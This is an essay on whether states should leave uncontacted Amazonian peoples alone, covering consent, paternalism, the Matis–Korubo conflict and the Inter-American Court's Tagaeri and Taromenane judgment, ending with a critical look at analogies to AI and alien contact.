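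An approach is good evidence that a group wants contact only if a group that did not want contact would have been unlikely to make it. Suppose, for illustration, that an outsider initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a group wants lasting contact. On secure land, a group that wants contact might have a 50 per cent chance of approaching in a given period, against 5 per cent for one that wants to be left alone. Seeing an approach would then raise the outsider's estimate from 10 to about 53 per cent. If the groups instead lived in a forest with no game, those chances might be 50 and 40 per cent. The same approach would then raise the estimate only to about 12 per cent, because hungry people may approach outsiders for food even if they don't want lasting contact.

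Some approaches are hostile. The Pulitzer Center describes how 100 Mashco Piro men entered the Peruvian village of Monte Salvado in 2014, while most residents were away voting. They broke windows, killed dogs and chickens, and chased away four people. Some locals later blamed hunger, since a species of wild pig had become rare and floods had reduced the supply of turtle eggs. A Gazeta do Acre (2024) reported FUNAI's view that isolated Mashco were appearing more often in Brazil, possibly because of extreme weather and pressures on the Peruvian side. Neither loggers nor weather can explain every movement, but both can push people towards villages they would otherwise avoid.

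Three other Awá, from elsewhere in Maranhão, were able to explain their decision. The sisters Amakaria and Jakarewyj, and Jakarewyj's son Irahoa, lived alone in the forest until loggers closed in about a decade before the approach at Tawari. Awá from a settled village found them among trees marked for felling, within earshot of chainsaws and tractors. Oropeza quotes one of the villagers: "Come with us; if not, the loggers will kill you." Irahoa later said they had been frightened and cornered.

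Sarah Shenker of Survival International, who met the two sisters and Irahoa in late 2015, says that they had caught influenza and tuberculosis in the forest, were too weak to hunt, and needed the village to survive. Survival later reported that the sisters went back to the forest after they recovered, while Irahoa stayed. The sisters' return is much better evidence of what they wanted than their arrival, because by then they knew both lives and were well enough to choose. Members of one family can also choose differently, which a policy that treats the Awá as a single group may overlook.

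Brief visits are also easy to misread. In February 2025 a young isolated man walked into a riverside community on the Purus, in Amazonas state, and returned to the forest about a day later. In discussing Tawari, the ministry warned that a short encounter does not mean a group has given up its isolation.

A request made under duress still counts. People who ask for yams because they are starving do want yams, and a government that ignored them to preserve their isolation would be abandoning them. But they have asked only for food, not for a school, a mission, a new village or the opening of the forest to anyone else. FUNAI could leave food where the group will find it, as it leaves tools in Massaco, while police remove the intruders who may have caused the shortage. If the Awá kept coming after the forest was safe and the game had recovered, that would be much better evidence that they wanted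 company.

Health workers may not be able to wait that long. Each visit is another chance of infection, and after enough visits vaccination could be safer than keeping a distance. So far the Awá have asked only for food. Vaccinating them would mean approaching and touching them, and explaining an injection across a language barrier.

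## Is leaving people alone respect or paternalism?

A health worker would have to stand close enough to the Awá to infect them just to ask whether they want a vaccine. Any attempt to consult isolated people has the same problem. Consent to contact means little unless people understand what they are agreeing to, including the diseases, the likely pressure on their land and the help on offer. Explaining this takes an interpreter and probably weeks of conversation, which is already contact. An informed refusal requires the same conversation, so a group can give a fully informed answer only after it has lost the option of staying uncontacted.

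In *Liberal Citizenship and the Isolated Tribes of Brazil*, the philosopher Luara Ferracioli argues that Brazil's no-contact policy is paternalistic, meaning it limits what people can do or learn, without their agreement, for their own good. She compares the officials who designed it to colonial rulers who thought they were civilising their subjects, because both decided how other people would live without consulting them. She says a state that regards its citizens as free and equal must ask them how they want to live.

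But leaving people alone does not require their informed refusal in the way that intervening requires their informed consent. A surgeon needs a patient's consent to operate, but can leave a stranger alone without asking. Because contact cannot be undone, waiting is usually safer when nobody can ask people whether they want it. The comparison with surgery is limited, though, because a surgeon who knows that someone has a treatable illness ought to tell them.

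Even a long briefing might not prepare people to decide about contact. The philosophy book *Uncontacted Peoples* considers whether contact is a "transformative choice", one that changes people so much that they cannot judge it properly beforehand. Someone raised in a forest longhouse could learn that towns have hospitals and paid work and still not know how she would feel about them ten years later. Outsiders are no better placed to judge what she would be giving up.

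### Does an arrow count as an answer?

Isolated people can show what they do not want without talking to outsiders. Survival International's *This man made first contact with 9 uncontacted tribes* includes a photograph of crossed spears on a path in an area of northern Peru where an oil company was working. In *Indigenous Networks and Evangelical Frontiers*, Brightman and Grotti (2017) treat such barriers, and avoiding outsiders in general, as a rejection of contact.

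Ferracioli exempts groups that have clearly refused contact from her argument. This is a large concession, since most isolated groups know that outsiders exist and avoid them. But she argues that a hostile first meeting may only show fear, and that people whose great-grandparents fled into the forest have not themselves agreed to stay there. She also notes that Brazil officially justified its policy on grounds of health and self-determination, without mentioning any refusal. FUNAI has more recently come closer to relying on consent, by making isolation depend on "the group's decision".

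If a group shoots arrows at loggers, we still don't know how it would receive a doctor. The Sentinelese are a clearer case, because until 1991 they turned away even visitors who brought gifts. The Conversation's *North Sentinel Island* asks whether a right to autonomy must include a right to be left alone. It need not, since the islanders might want visitors to trade on the beach and leave by evening. But autonomy does include deciding who may land, and so far the islanders have nearly always refused visitors.

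### Fear, and what people say afterwards

After the missionary John Chau's death, Kim Hill said that "no groups want to live isolated forever" and that "they do it out of fear," according to ASU News' *Should uncontacted peoples remain isolated forever?*. Savage Minds' *A good article on 'uncontacted tribes'* (2014) quotes the journalist Rachel Nuwer, who also thinks the motive is almost always fear and traces that fear to a history of murder and enslavement.

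Hill's evidence comes from people who have lived both in isolation and after contact. In their 2016 satellite study, Walker and colleagues report a "unanimous consensus" in interviews after contact that people had stayed away mainly because they feared extermination and slavery. They also wanted to trade, especially for steel axes and machetes, and were eager for new ideas. If people stay isolated because they believe outsiders still massacre and enslave, then leaving them alone also leaves them with a mistaken belief that someone could correct.

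This testimony deserves weight, but it is a brief remark in a study of forest clearings, with no count of the people interviewed. It also leaves out everyone who died. If contact killed 40 people in a group of 100 and all 60 survivors later said it was worth it, an interviewer would record unanimous approval from only 60 per cent of the original group. The dead may well have avoided contact for the same reasons as the survivors, so leaving them out weakens Hill's claim about fear less than it weakens any claim that people were glad of contact.

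People's wishes after contact can also depend on what contact did to them. The Akuriyo were hunter-gatherers in Suriname. Around 1970, missionaries and converts from a neighbouring people, the Trio, brought them out of the forest. Many fell victim to disease, anxiety and shock. According to Brightman and Grotti, the few who survived came to live among the Trio in a subordinate position. They now hope to become Trio themselves and disparage the wild food they used to eat. An interviewer might take this as approval of village life, even though the Akuriyo do not describe leaving the forest as their own choice. The Trio, by contrast, say that they chose to move to the mission villages.

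Other witnesses regret contact. Truthout's *Uncontacted Tribes Don't Need the "Protection" of Western Anthropologists*, a reply to Walker and Hill, quotes an Awá man named Wamaxua, who had a good life in the forest. If he met uncontacted Awá, he would tell them that "there's nothing in the outside for you". The article opposes contact and Walker and Hill support it, so each side had reason to select witnesses who agreed. Together, the accounts show that people who come out are not all grateful, nor do they all wish they had stayed.

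The fear of outsiders is also partly justified. The Txapanawa said that outsiders had shot most of their old people shortly before the group walked into Simpatia. Walker and Hill had doubted that groups would choose isolation if they had "full information", but Brightman and Grotti ask who on the Amazon frontier could supply it. A group that learned the truth would no longer fear being enslaved by FUNAI, but it would have a new reason to fear visitors, because a visitor's cough can kill a family.

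Truthout asks what group would leave the forest if it could first see the Guarani of Brazil, among whom a nine-year-old had killed herself. An honest briefing for such a group would have to include the Guarani, but also the Ache at Puerto Barra, none of whom died from contact.

Even if Hill is right about fear, that does not justify landing uninvited. Survival International says people used his remark to justify Chau's journey, but Hill himself advised finding out what the islanders want. Walker and colleagues likewise say that if isolated people refuse peaceful contact, governments should do more to protect their land.

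### Medicine and knowledge

Kenan Malik, a British writer, objects to what the policy withholds from uncontacted peoples. In *No Contact*, an essay on his blog Pandaemonium, he responds to news that satellite images had revealed about 200 people in the Javari Valley whom FUNAI intended to leave alone. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Norman Geras, which asks whether humans on a distant planet with far better technology than ours would have a duty to stay away or to offer us their knowledge. Malik accepts that contact can cause devastating epidemics. But doctors could also treat the illnesses that isolated people already have, and nobody counts the women who die in childbirth for lack of medical care.

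Wong, in *Should We Contact Uncontacted Peoples?*, argues that contact can be a duty. He adapts Peter Singer's principle that people who can prevent something very bad, without giving up anything comparable, ought to do so. Wong assumes that the people making contact are trying to provide goods and opportunities, as Brazil's officials often were. But a duty to rescue applies when the rescue is likely to work, and in this case the rescuers may bring disease and then leave when the budget runs out. A government that wants Amazonian peoples to have medicine can start with the villages that have already asked for it. These objections hold for now, but they would not if a government could reliably provide the care.

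The policy also withholds knowledge from uncontacted peoples. Ferracioli calls this "paternalism by omission" and compares it to a manager who does not tell a woman on his team about a promotion because he expects her to face sexism in the new job. He has not stopped her from applying, but he has decided for her. The comparison leaves out the risk that contact will infect people with diseases such as influenza. An official who stays away for that reason is not judging their ability to choose.

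Some defenders of the policy do doubt Indigenous people's judgement. Possuelo writes in the Survival International article that an Indigenous person "cannot evaluate the delusions of our world" and would see only "a huge bazaar". His worry had a basis, because he had watched attraction fronts use axes and pots as bait. But the Xavante leader Paulo Supretaprã describes the same practice without doubting anyone's judgement. In Arisi and Milanez (2017), *Isolados e ilhados*, he says that the gifts drew his people in the same way that his people tame animals, by slowly offering food. The givers had concealed what would follow, so his people could not have evaluated the bargain, however good their judgement was.

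A thought experiment can separate caution about disease from doubts about a group's competence. Suppose FUNAI could deliver a germ-free recording, in the group's own language, that explained vaccines, epidemics and roads. The Bible players found among the Korubo suggest that a recorded message can reach people without a preacher. An official worried only about infection would have no objection in principle, but one who wanted to keep the group innocent of the outside world would still object. In practice, outsiders may not know the language, a recording cannot answer questions, and its makers would choose what to leave out.

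### Whose culture, and whose choice?

Malik thinks the deeper motive is the Romantic belief that each people has its own natural course of development, which outsiders would spoil. He quotes Possuelo asking why a country that protects threatened animal species cannot also protect a unique ethnic group. An Indian officer similarly called uncontacted peoples a "treasure", according to The Conversation. Ferracioli asks who has an interest in keeping one culture free from the influence of another, and argues that a liberal state may not restrict its citizens' freedom in order to keep their culture unique.

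The criticism fits some of the policy's language better than its history. As a reader pointed out to Malik, the policy grew out of the failure to make contact without killing people. FUNAI also leaves metal tools for the Massaco group, which suggests it isn't trying to preserve their way of life unchanged. The Romantic view isn't confined to city people, either. Scientific American found that contacted peoples in Colombia regarded their isolated neighbours with awe and fear and envied the purity of their culture.

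The harder problem is that a group's members may disagree. The men who shoot arrows at a boat also decide for the people who stayed in the houses, and outsiders do not know whether a woman who wanted to leave could do so. Ferracioli assumes that isolated groups do not practise slavery, mass rape or torture unless there is strong evidence that they do, and that overflights and field trips could supply such evidence. But people flying over a village can hardly see how its residents treat one another.

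Children have even less say. In Ferracioli's ideal arrangement, a group would consider its options and could then ask the state to keep others out, and each later generation could reconsider. But each new consultation would bring another risk of infection. Children everywhere grow up in a society they did not choose, and contact also limits their choices, since a child born afterwards cannot choose the life her parents left.

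Adults can leave isolation, as the Awá and Txapanawa did. Richard Evans, another of Malik's readers, pointed out that Brazil restricts outsiders, not isolated people, many of whom live within a few days' walk of a town. Malik replied that the choice should be theirs, but he did not explain how a rule that binds only outsiders takes it away. Still, a right to leave is worth less to people who do not know what life outside offers, or who would have to walk past armed loggers.

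Someone who leaves and later returns may also infect those who stayed. Health workers should offer treatment and vaccination to anyone who comes out, and explain the danger of returning as well as they can across the language barrier. They should not hold that person against her will or treat one departure as the whole group's consent to contact. Holder, in *Self-determination as a basic human right*, says that the draft UN declaration on Indigenous rights treated a people's self-determination and its members' human rights as each necessary for the other. Isolated groups illustrate why, since their members cannot choose to stay in a forest that ranchers have cleared, and a group's right to its forest does little for a member who is not free to leave it.

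### The Matis, the Korubo and FUNAI

A no-contact policy also affects Indigenous neighbours, who may be relatives of the people it protects. Arisi and Milanez studied a conflict in the Javari Valley between isolated Korubo and the Matis, some of whom descend from two Korubo girls the Matis had abducted, probably in the 1930s. FUNAI contacted the Matis between 1976 and 1978, during oil exploration, and about two-thirds of them are thought to have died. In 1996 Matis interpreters helped Possuelo's team contact a Korubo group.

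In the mid-2000s, Matis families began returning to the Coari river, where isolated Korubo lived. The Matis had left the river after contact, and FUNAI staff tried to dissuade them from going back. The Matis reported by radio that Korubo were appearing near their gardens and warned of a possible clash. On 5 December 2014, Korubo killed two Matis men, one of them a health worker. Indigenous leaders asked FUNAI to mediate and to meet them in Brasília, but the agency's leadership did not respond.

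The Matis later retaliated, and FUNAI estimated that between 8 and 15 Korubo died in the attack. In September and October 2015 the Matis made contact with 21 other Korubo. If those 21 were the only survivors, the attack killed between 28 and 42 per cent of the group.

Carlos Travassos, who headed FUNAI's unit for isolated peoples, said the Matis had forced the contact and seized children. He described a long history of fighting between the two peoples and said one people's autonomy must never override another's. The Matis blamed FUNAI's mistakes and inaction. In early 2016, Indigenous protesters occupied the agency's office in Atalaia do Norte and drove out its local coordinator.

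Arisi and Milanez accuse FUNAI officials of ignoring and denying Indigenous self-determination. They ask who can represent people who refuse contact, since the Korubo never appointed FUNAI to speak for them. In March 2016 FUNAI condemned Matis violence against a government worker as both disrespect for the agency and a threat to the Korubo, as though the agency and the Korubo had the same interests. The Matis had asked Arisi and Milanez to publicise their complaints, and the resulting account is more sympathetic to the Matis than to FUNAI and does not establish what the isolated Korubo wanted.

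The Matis had a strong claim to take part in decisions about their gardens, their safety and their relatives, but no claim to decide for the Korubo, least of all after killing some of them. Travassos's principle is sound, but it also limits FUNAI. The agency may keep intruders away from people it cannot consult, but it should not present its own views as theirs. It could also have met the Matis without approaching any isolated people.

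Other neighbours disagree about what kinship requires. Valmir, a Kaxinawá man quoted in Truthout, says his people protect the land of nearby uncontacted groups by "staying away". An Indigenous statement from Peru, published by Forest Peoples Programme, rejects any attempt to impose a way of life that "our brothers in isolation" have refused.

Trio missionaries also want more "brothers", by which they mean fellow Christians. In 2011 Brightman and Grotti learned that some of these missionaries had crossed from Suriname into Brazil, visited a group of Zo'é and brought a boy back to their own village. The two anthropologists conclude that states should protect isolated people from Indigenous missionaries as well as foreign ones. States can respect the Trio's traditions without letting them convert the Zo'é.

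### A rule against intruding

Ferracioli concludes that isolation is illegitimate by liberal standards, but that contact is also unjustified while Brazil lacks suitable health workers and officials who could help people resist pressure to assimilate. This dilemma is sharpest if the state has decided that a group will live in isolation, and much weaker if it has only told outsiders not to intrude.

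This narrower rule withstands most of the criticism because it allows people to respond to someone who walks up and asks for yams. Even Truthout says that no serious commentator wants to prohibit groups from seeking contact. Turning away an adult who asks for medicine, in order to keep her people uncontacted, would be ordinary paternalism. A Survival International article in Time says of contact, "it is their risk to take", which implies that isolated people may choose it.

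The reasons behind the no-contact rule affect how officials apply it. The risk of infection, threats to land and signs of refusal can all change, so officials who rely on these reasons have to reconsider the rule when a group starts visiting its neighbours or better medical care becomes available. They might then offer to talk from a safe distance, and accept the group's refusal if nobody comes. Officials who think that isolated people cannot judge the outside world, or that their culture is a national treasure, would never have a reason to reconsider.

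Predicting that contact will happen does not justify making it. A commentator in Mongabay's *Respecting uncontacted peoples can protect biodiversity and our humanity* (2025) argues that people who call contact inevitable are themselves paternalistic, because they assume they know what is best for isolated communities. The criticism is fair when the person making the prediction also issues the logging permits, but less fair to a doctor who sees an armed gang approaching a village and thinks somebody should warn the people there.

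Even so, some people would leave if they knew that a clinic existed, and under the rule they may never find out. Governments can reduce this problem by keeping staffed posts near isolated groups, with interpreters where anyone speaks a related language, so that people who come out to look can ask questions and still go home.

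## What does the law require of the stronger party?

The law now requires Ecuador to treat a group's isolation as the group's own decision, and to protect it without waiting for proof that a project would do harm. These duties come from the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Caso Pueblos Indígenas Tagaeri y Taromenane Vs. Ecuador* (Corte Interamericana de Derechos Humanos, 2024). The court, which hears cases against countries in the Americas that have accepted its authority, decided the case in September 2024 and published the ruling in March 2025. Inter-American bodies had issued urgent orders about isolated peoples before, as Murcia Riaño notes in *Pueblos indígenas. Aislamiento voluntario* (2025), but this was the court's first judgment on their rights.

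### The zone, the oil fields and the killings

The Tagaeri and Taromenane live in and around Yasuní National Park, in the Ecuadorian Amazon. They are related to the Waorani, some of whom have been in contact with the wider society since the 1950s. Both groups hunt, fish and gather, and move with the seasons, so nobody can draw an exact boundary around their land.

In 1999 Ecuador declared part of this forest permanently closed to oil, mining and logging. The decree gave officials 120 days to set the boundary, but they took until January 2007. The government then added a buffer 10 kilometres wide. *Voto parcialmente disidente de Jueza Nancy Hernández López* (2024) reports that the buffer's rules banned new roads and oil facilities but let companies with existing permits keep working there. In 2019, after a referendum, the government enlarged the zone to 8,185 square kilometres, about twice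 the size of Arariboia.

Oil fields surround the zone. In 2013 the National Assembly declared drilling in two of them, Blocks 31 and 43, to be in the national interest. It kept the ban inside the zone but did not extend it to the buffer, which both blocks overlap. In January 2010 the environment ministry reported evidence of isolated people at a third field, Armadillo. Officials ordered the company to carry out an environmental audit that covered these people. The company refused because the field lay outside both the zone and the buffer, and that April another minister told the company it should be free to operate.

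The court's official summary also describes three attacks on isolated people. In May 2003 nine Waorani killed between 12 and 26 Taromenane. In April 2006 attackers killed an unknown number more. Marcelo dos Santos of FUNAI may have meant this attack when he spoke of 20 deaths in Ecuador. On 5 March 2013 Taromenane speared a Waorani couple, Ompore and Buganey, to death. Officials went to the area but took no concrete action. On 30 March between 12 and 18 of the couple's relatives killed 30 to 50 people in revenge, including children. They carried off two sisters, aged about six and two, whom the court calls C. and D.

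### From self-determination to precaution

The judges began with self-determination, a people's right to decide its own political status and way of life. Most Indigenous peoples exercise this right partly by negotiating with the state, and the court held that isolated peoples exercise it by avoiding contact. Its test for any state action that concerns them is whether officials took the precautions needed to avoid contact and stopped other people from forcing it. The court added that respecting isolation "doesn't mean abandoning this population to its fate", in Mongabay's translation.

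The court next considered the rule that a state must normally consult Indigenous peoples before it approves a project on their land. In an earlier case, about the U'wa of Colombia, it had held that if a people refuses to take part in a proper consultation, the state must treat that people as opposed to the project. A state cannot even invite isolated peoples to a consultation, for the same reason that it cannot ask for their consent to contact.

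The court therefore replaced the meeting with a rule about how officials decide. In every project or decision that could affect isolated people, officials must consider the group's choice to remain isolated, apply the precautionary principle, and keep their measures proportionate to the likely effect on the group's way of life. They cannot read a group's silence as permission. But they still weigh its interests themselves, and nobody in the group can check whether they did so honestly. To partly address this, the court required states to let a wide range of people bring cases on an isolated group's behalf. It found that Ecuador had no clear procedure for challenging the zone's boundary or enforcing its protection.

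Under the precautionary principle, lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious or irreversible harm. The judges took the principle from environmental law and counted contact itself as the irreversible harm. Because nobody may visit uncontacted peoples, nobody can measure in advance what drilling will do to them. A state that waited for proof would probably get it only after the damage was done.

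Ecuador failed this test. In March and September 2018, government patrols found signs of isolated people south of Blocks 31 and 43. In 2019 the human rights secretariat warned the environment ministry that work near the buffer could affect them. Ecuador gave the court no evidence that anyone had considered these findings when deciding on permits. The judges found that Ecuador's rules for oil workers who came across isolated people applied too late to count as precaution. By the same reasoning, a contingency plan like the one at Tawari would not excuse a government that had approved drilling nearby.

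*The Justiciability of the Precautionary Principle in the Tagaeri and Taromenane*, by the Ecuadorian lawyer Juan Auz, explains why this was new. The European Court of Human Rights had used precaution to lower the standard of proof for other duties. The Inter-American Court treated precaution as an enforceable duty in itself and found that Ecuador had failed to guarantee it. An oil permit can now violate isolated people's rights even if nobody proves that it harmed them.

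The judges preferred to protect the two peoples' land with a zone that can grow as they move. The court did not order Ecuador to grant them a registered title, although Indigenous peoples often fight for one. A title needs a named owner, and outsiders do not know how these groups organise themselves. Titled land would also become private property under Ecuadorian law, and might lose the protection of the constitutional ban on extraction.

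### Restraining others, and listening after contact

A state must leave isolated people alone and also restrain loggers, companies and hostile neighbours. Ecuador had built a monitoring station and checkpoints and sent out patrols, but illegal loggers still got in, and the court held that the protection had not worked.

The judges were more cautious about the killings. They found that Ecuador had known of a real and immediate danger before all three attacks, but they had too little information about what the state could have done in 2003 and 2006. In 2013, it had 25 days between the couple's deaths and the reprisal. According to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' *For the First Time, the I/A Court H.R. Rules on the Scope* (2025), Ecuador's measures lacked an "intercultural approach" that could have prevented the relatives' revenge. The court held Ecuador responsible for failing to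 protect the victims' lives.

Protection from contact had already failed for C. and D. Sending the girls home would have endangered both them and their group, so the court considered the loss of their isolation irreparable. But officials could now talk to the girls and, the court held, should have asked them what they wanted.

Instead, the state left the sisters in separate communities, with families linked to their captors. The civil registry lists D. as the daughter of one of the alleged attackers. In November 2013 C. was taken to hospital, and the transfer traumatised her. She was then flown by helicopter to a third community, Bameno, for an initial thirty days. She stayed there, though the state never formally decided that she should. In 2021, when she was about 14, officials learned that she was pregnant. Health workers later tested her blood without her consent, which the court treated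 as violating her dignity and her right to information.

The court thought officials could have heard the views of even a six-year-old, in a way suited to her age. It ordered Ecuador to ask each sister whether she wants to rebuild a relationship with the other. So after contact, the state again has the ordinary duty to ask people what they want, and it owes that duty to each person as well as to the group.

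### Where the rules came from

The court derived these duties by interpreting the American Convention on Human Rights, a binding treaty, in light of other documents, several of which are not binding.

| Document | Does it bind states? | What it offers isolated peoples |
|---|---|---|
| Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization | Yes, if they ratify it, as Ecuador has | A general duty to consult Indigenous peoples |
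| UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) | No | Self-determination and a say over land, with no special rule on isolation |
| UN guidelines on isolated and recently contacted peoples (2012) | No | Land closed to outsiders, a buffer, and a precautionary approach |
| American Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2016) | No | An explicit right to remain in isolation |

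The UN human rights office wrote the 2012 guidelines after consultations in seven South American countries. They describe isolation as one way of exercising self-determination, which links the guidelines to the UN Declaration, but they also say that a group's wish or need for contact may change. They allow states to monitor isolated people permanently if the methods involve no contact. They also recommend a temporary ban on entering or using these people's land, which lasts until the people themselves decide whether they want a title to it.

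### Three judges object

Three of the seven judges disagreed with parts of the ruling. One of them, Humberto Sierra Porto, objected that the majority had based a binding duty on non-binding guidelines. This objection is only partly fair, because the court had already applied precaution in a 2017 advisory opinion on the environment and in a case about pollution in La Oroya, Peru.

Patricia Pérez Goldberg replied, in effect, that those precedents concerned life, personal integrity and health. She thought the majority had not explained how precaution could also protect collective property and self-determination. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Precaution as Obligation?* (2025), Auz, who welcomes the court's boldness, calls this complaint reasonable "to an extent". The judges could more easily have relied on the rights to life and health, since contact also endangers the lives and health of isolated people.

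Sierra Porto's more serious worry was that the duty has no limit. He argued that it could forbid oil work anywhere in the country where isolated people might one day appear. The ruling does set some limits, since measures must be proportionate and a new commission is to recommend redrawing the zone only after confirming that people have been present outside it for more than two years. But the court did not say how much evidence triggers precaution before then, or how far a well must be from a footprint. A government could also escape the duty by not looking for footprints, which is a real danger in countries where officials have already tried to suppress such evidence.

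Hernández López also argued that nobody had explored or drilled in Blocks 31 and 43, so the court was condemning Ecuador for harm that never happened. A footnote in his own dissent contradicts this by citing a ministry report of 26 incidents in the two blocks between 2016 and 2020, including crude oil spills.

He also objects that the majority treated every intrusion as proof of failure, when a state owes a reasonable effort rather than a guaranteed result. This objection has some force for the loggers, since no government can completely monitor 8,000 square kilometres of forest, but much less for the 2013 attack, because the state had more than three weeks' warning.

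Hernández López criticised the evidence. Isolated people cannot testify, so the majority relied partly on the experiences of neighbouring peoples. She pointed out that some of these neighbours are rivals of the isolated groups, and that the court had no anthropological study showing that the neighbours and the isolated groups live in similar ways.

The killings support her claim about the rivalry, but how much the rivalry affects Waorani testimony depends on the question. A Waorani hunter can say whether generators and helicopters drive game away, because he hunts the same animals as the Taromenane. He is a much less reliable source on what the Taromenane want or who started a feud. The comparative study she asked for would be better evidence, but anthropologists would have to write half of it without meeting the people it describes.

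### What has Ecuador done since?

Ecuadorians had already voted in August 2023 to leave the oil in Block 43 in the ground indefinitely, with 59 per cent in favour. The government set up a committee to carry out the decision in May 2024, but gave it no budget of its own and no members from the Indigenous peoples affected. The court gave Ecuador one year from the ruling's release to ban drilling in the block and plan the gradual removal of oil equipment from the buffer.

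That deadline passed in March 2026. In August, Waorani were still calling on the government to speed up the dismantling, according to La República's *Indígenas Waorani de Ecuador exigen cumplir con cierre de bloque petrolero* (2026). They also protested in Puyo, a town in the Ecuadorian Amazon, to mark three years since the vote. Amazon Watch is a campaign group, but the title of its *Three Years After Ecuador's Historic Yasuní Vote, the Oil Still Flows* (2026) is consistent with the Waorani's demands. Some dismantling may have begun, but the block had not closed.

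The court also gave Ecuador six months to create the commission that will review the zone's boundary. The commission must include Waorani who live nearby, and it must report every two years on sightings outside the zone. Mongabay wrote in March 2025 that Ecuador had funded a new commission, but this probably refers to the court's order to fund one.

Waorani membership matters because a larger zone also restricts people who are already in contact. In 2022 Ecuador's Constitutional Court struck down parts of the 2019 decree because the government had not consulted them. The Inter-American Court can demand reports and keep the case open until Ecuador complies, but it cannot close a well itself.

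### Brazil and Peru

The judgment binds only Ecuador, although experts think it could strengthen the case for legal protection elsewhere in Latin America, according to EcoAméricas' *Court finds Ecuador violated rights of isolated tribes*. Other governments would struggle to meet the court's standards. The judges faulted Ecuador for taking eight years to mark out the zone, and the Kawahiva in Brazil waited more than three times as long. Brazil would argue in its defence that it can close land by temporary order in the meantime.

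Peru would have more trouble meeting the court's rule on exceptions. A state may allow entry or extraction on isolated peoples' land only to protect them better or to deal with an emergency. The gas wells in the reserve that Peru created for the Yora and other peoples do not seem to serve either purpose.

Brazilian judges have recently sided with the Tapayuna and the Arara over their land, though both cases concern people already in contact. In Peru, by contrast, the politicians accused of denying that isolated peoples exist could block protection if their denial succeeds, because a 2006 law requires the state to recognise that a people exists before it can create a reserve for them. Venezuela does not officially recognise any isolated peoples and has no specific law to protect them.

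## How far does the comparison with AI hold?

The comparison holds fairly well for how the stronger side behaves, but badly for disease, the main reason for leaving isolated people alone. It is therefore a weak argument for keeping AI away from poorer societies and a better one for doubting the judgement of whoever brings AI to them.

### When an argument from analogy works

In an argument from analogy, we infer that two cases known to be alike in some ways are also alike in another. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that the other planets orbit the sun and rotate, as Earth does, and that several have moons. He thought it reasonable to suppose that they might have inhabitants too. The similarities were real, but a planet can have all of them and still have no air or water.

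The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains that adding up similarities is not a sound way to judge an analogy, because many of them are irrelevant to the conclusion. The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a stricter test in 1966. The shared features must be causally connected to the conclusion in the known case, and the new case must not lack any feature that was essential there.

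Hesse's test may be slightly too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and guessed that pointed metal would attract lightning as well. He was right, even though he did not know the cause. But he wrote "Let the experiment be made," treating the likeness as a reason to investigate.

In Brazil, the conclusion that outsiders should stay away rested on several facts together. Any visit, even to ask permission, could start an epidemic, and the deaths could not be undone. Staying away was also possible, at least where the state guarded the boundary. If any of these facts has no counterpart in the case of AI, the same conclusion may not follow, even if the two cases are alike in many other ways.

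### Star Trek and the zoo hypothesis

Writers imagined a no-contact rule long before Brazil adopted one. In Olaf Stapledon's 1937 novel *Star Maker*, superior beings hide from less advanced peoples to protect those peoples' independence of mind. In the 1960s, the television series *Star Trek* introduced the Prime Directive, a law that forbids starship crews to interfere with the development of less advanced worlds, or even to mention that other worlds exist. *The Prime Directive* (Michaud, 2015) connected this law with Peru's policy towards the Mashco Piro. Kenan Malik, in an essay on his blog Pandaemonium, called FUNAI's policy the "real life version" of the Prime Directive.

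The Prime Directive is a poor match for the no-contact policy by Hesse's test. The Directive protects what Starfleet regards as a culture's normal development and has nothing to do with infection. In one episode, Starfleet has let 60 peoples die out rather than interfere. By contrast, FUNAI may make contact when a group faces death, and isolated people may leave the forest whenever they choose.

A later series showed the text of the Directive, which includes a second rule for peoples who already know about other worlds. Crews may deal with them, but must first study their laws and traditions and keep within the limits those peoples set. Most societies that AI will affect have already heard of it, so this rule fits their situation better than the ban on contact.

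In 1973 the astronomer John Ball proposed a similar idea, the "zoo hypothesis", in which advanced aliens exist but deliberately hide from us. This would explain why nobody has found any, even though the galaxy is so old and large that many scientists expect intelligent life to be common. *Aliens on Earth. Are reports of close encounters correct?* (2012) describes several versions, from a total ban on visits to discreet study or occasional meddling. In all of them the aliens want to learn something, whereas a no-contact policy is meant to benefit the people left alone.

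Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, argues that if alien technology is common, the zoo hypothesis is the most plausible explanation for why we haven't seen any. But he sees no reason why many separate species would all keep the same no-contact rule, so he suspects that technological species are rare.

Forgan (2011), in *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, tested whether one early civilisation could pass its rule on to all the others. For each civilisation and the next one to arise, he calculated:

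H = c²t² − d²

Here t is the time between them, d is the distance and c is the speed of light. If H is negative, the second civilisation develops before any message from the first can reach it. Suppose the second arises 5,000 years later and 10,000 light years away. With c equal to one light year per year, H is 25 million minus 100 million, or −75 million, so the second has to make its own rules. Forgan simulated 30 galaxies with few civilisations, and the chain broke at least once in each.

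Forgan's equation does not apply to AI companies, because they can read one another's policies the same day. His simpler point, that a treaty of non-interference fails if a single civilisation breaks it, still applies. If ten companies each had a 95 per cent chance of keeping a promise to stay out of a region, and decided independently, the chance that all ten kept it would be 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. With 20 companies it would be 36 per cent. A government could improve those odds by punishing companies that broke the promise.

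Other writers put humanity in the place of the isolated people. The blog post *We are all Sentinelese* (2023) suggests that aliens leave us alone for our own good, as India leaves the Sentinelese alone. Richard Cocks, in VoegelinView's *Artificial Super Intelligence and the AI Apocalypse*, expects a morally superior AI to adopt its own Prime Directive, because ruling people would make them dependent. Stephen Hawking was less hopeful. *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (2017) quotes him comparing a visit by aliens to the arrival of Columbus, "which didn't turn out well for the Native Americans".

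India's ban and Columbus's voyage both happened, but each writer chose the case that suited the conclusion. Denning (2010), in *The History of Contact on Earth*, asked whether such examples are useful data about how people behave or only illustrations, and here they are only illustrations. Cocks assumes that the AI will be morally superior, which is what people worried about AI doubt.

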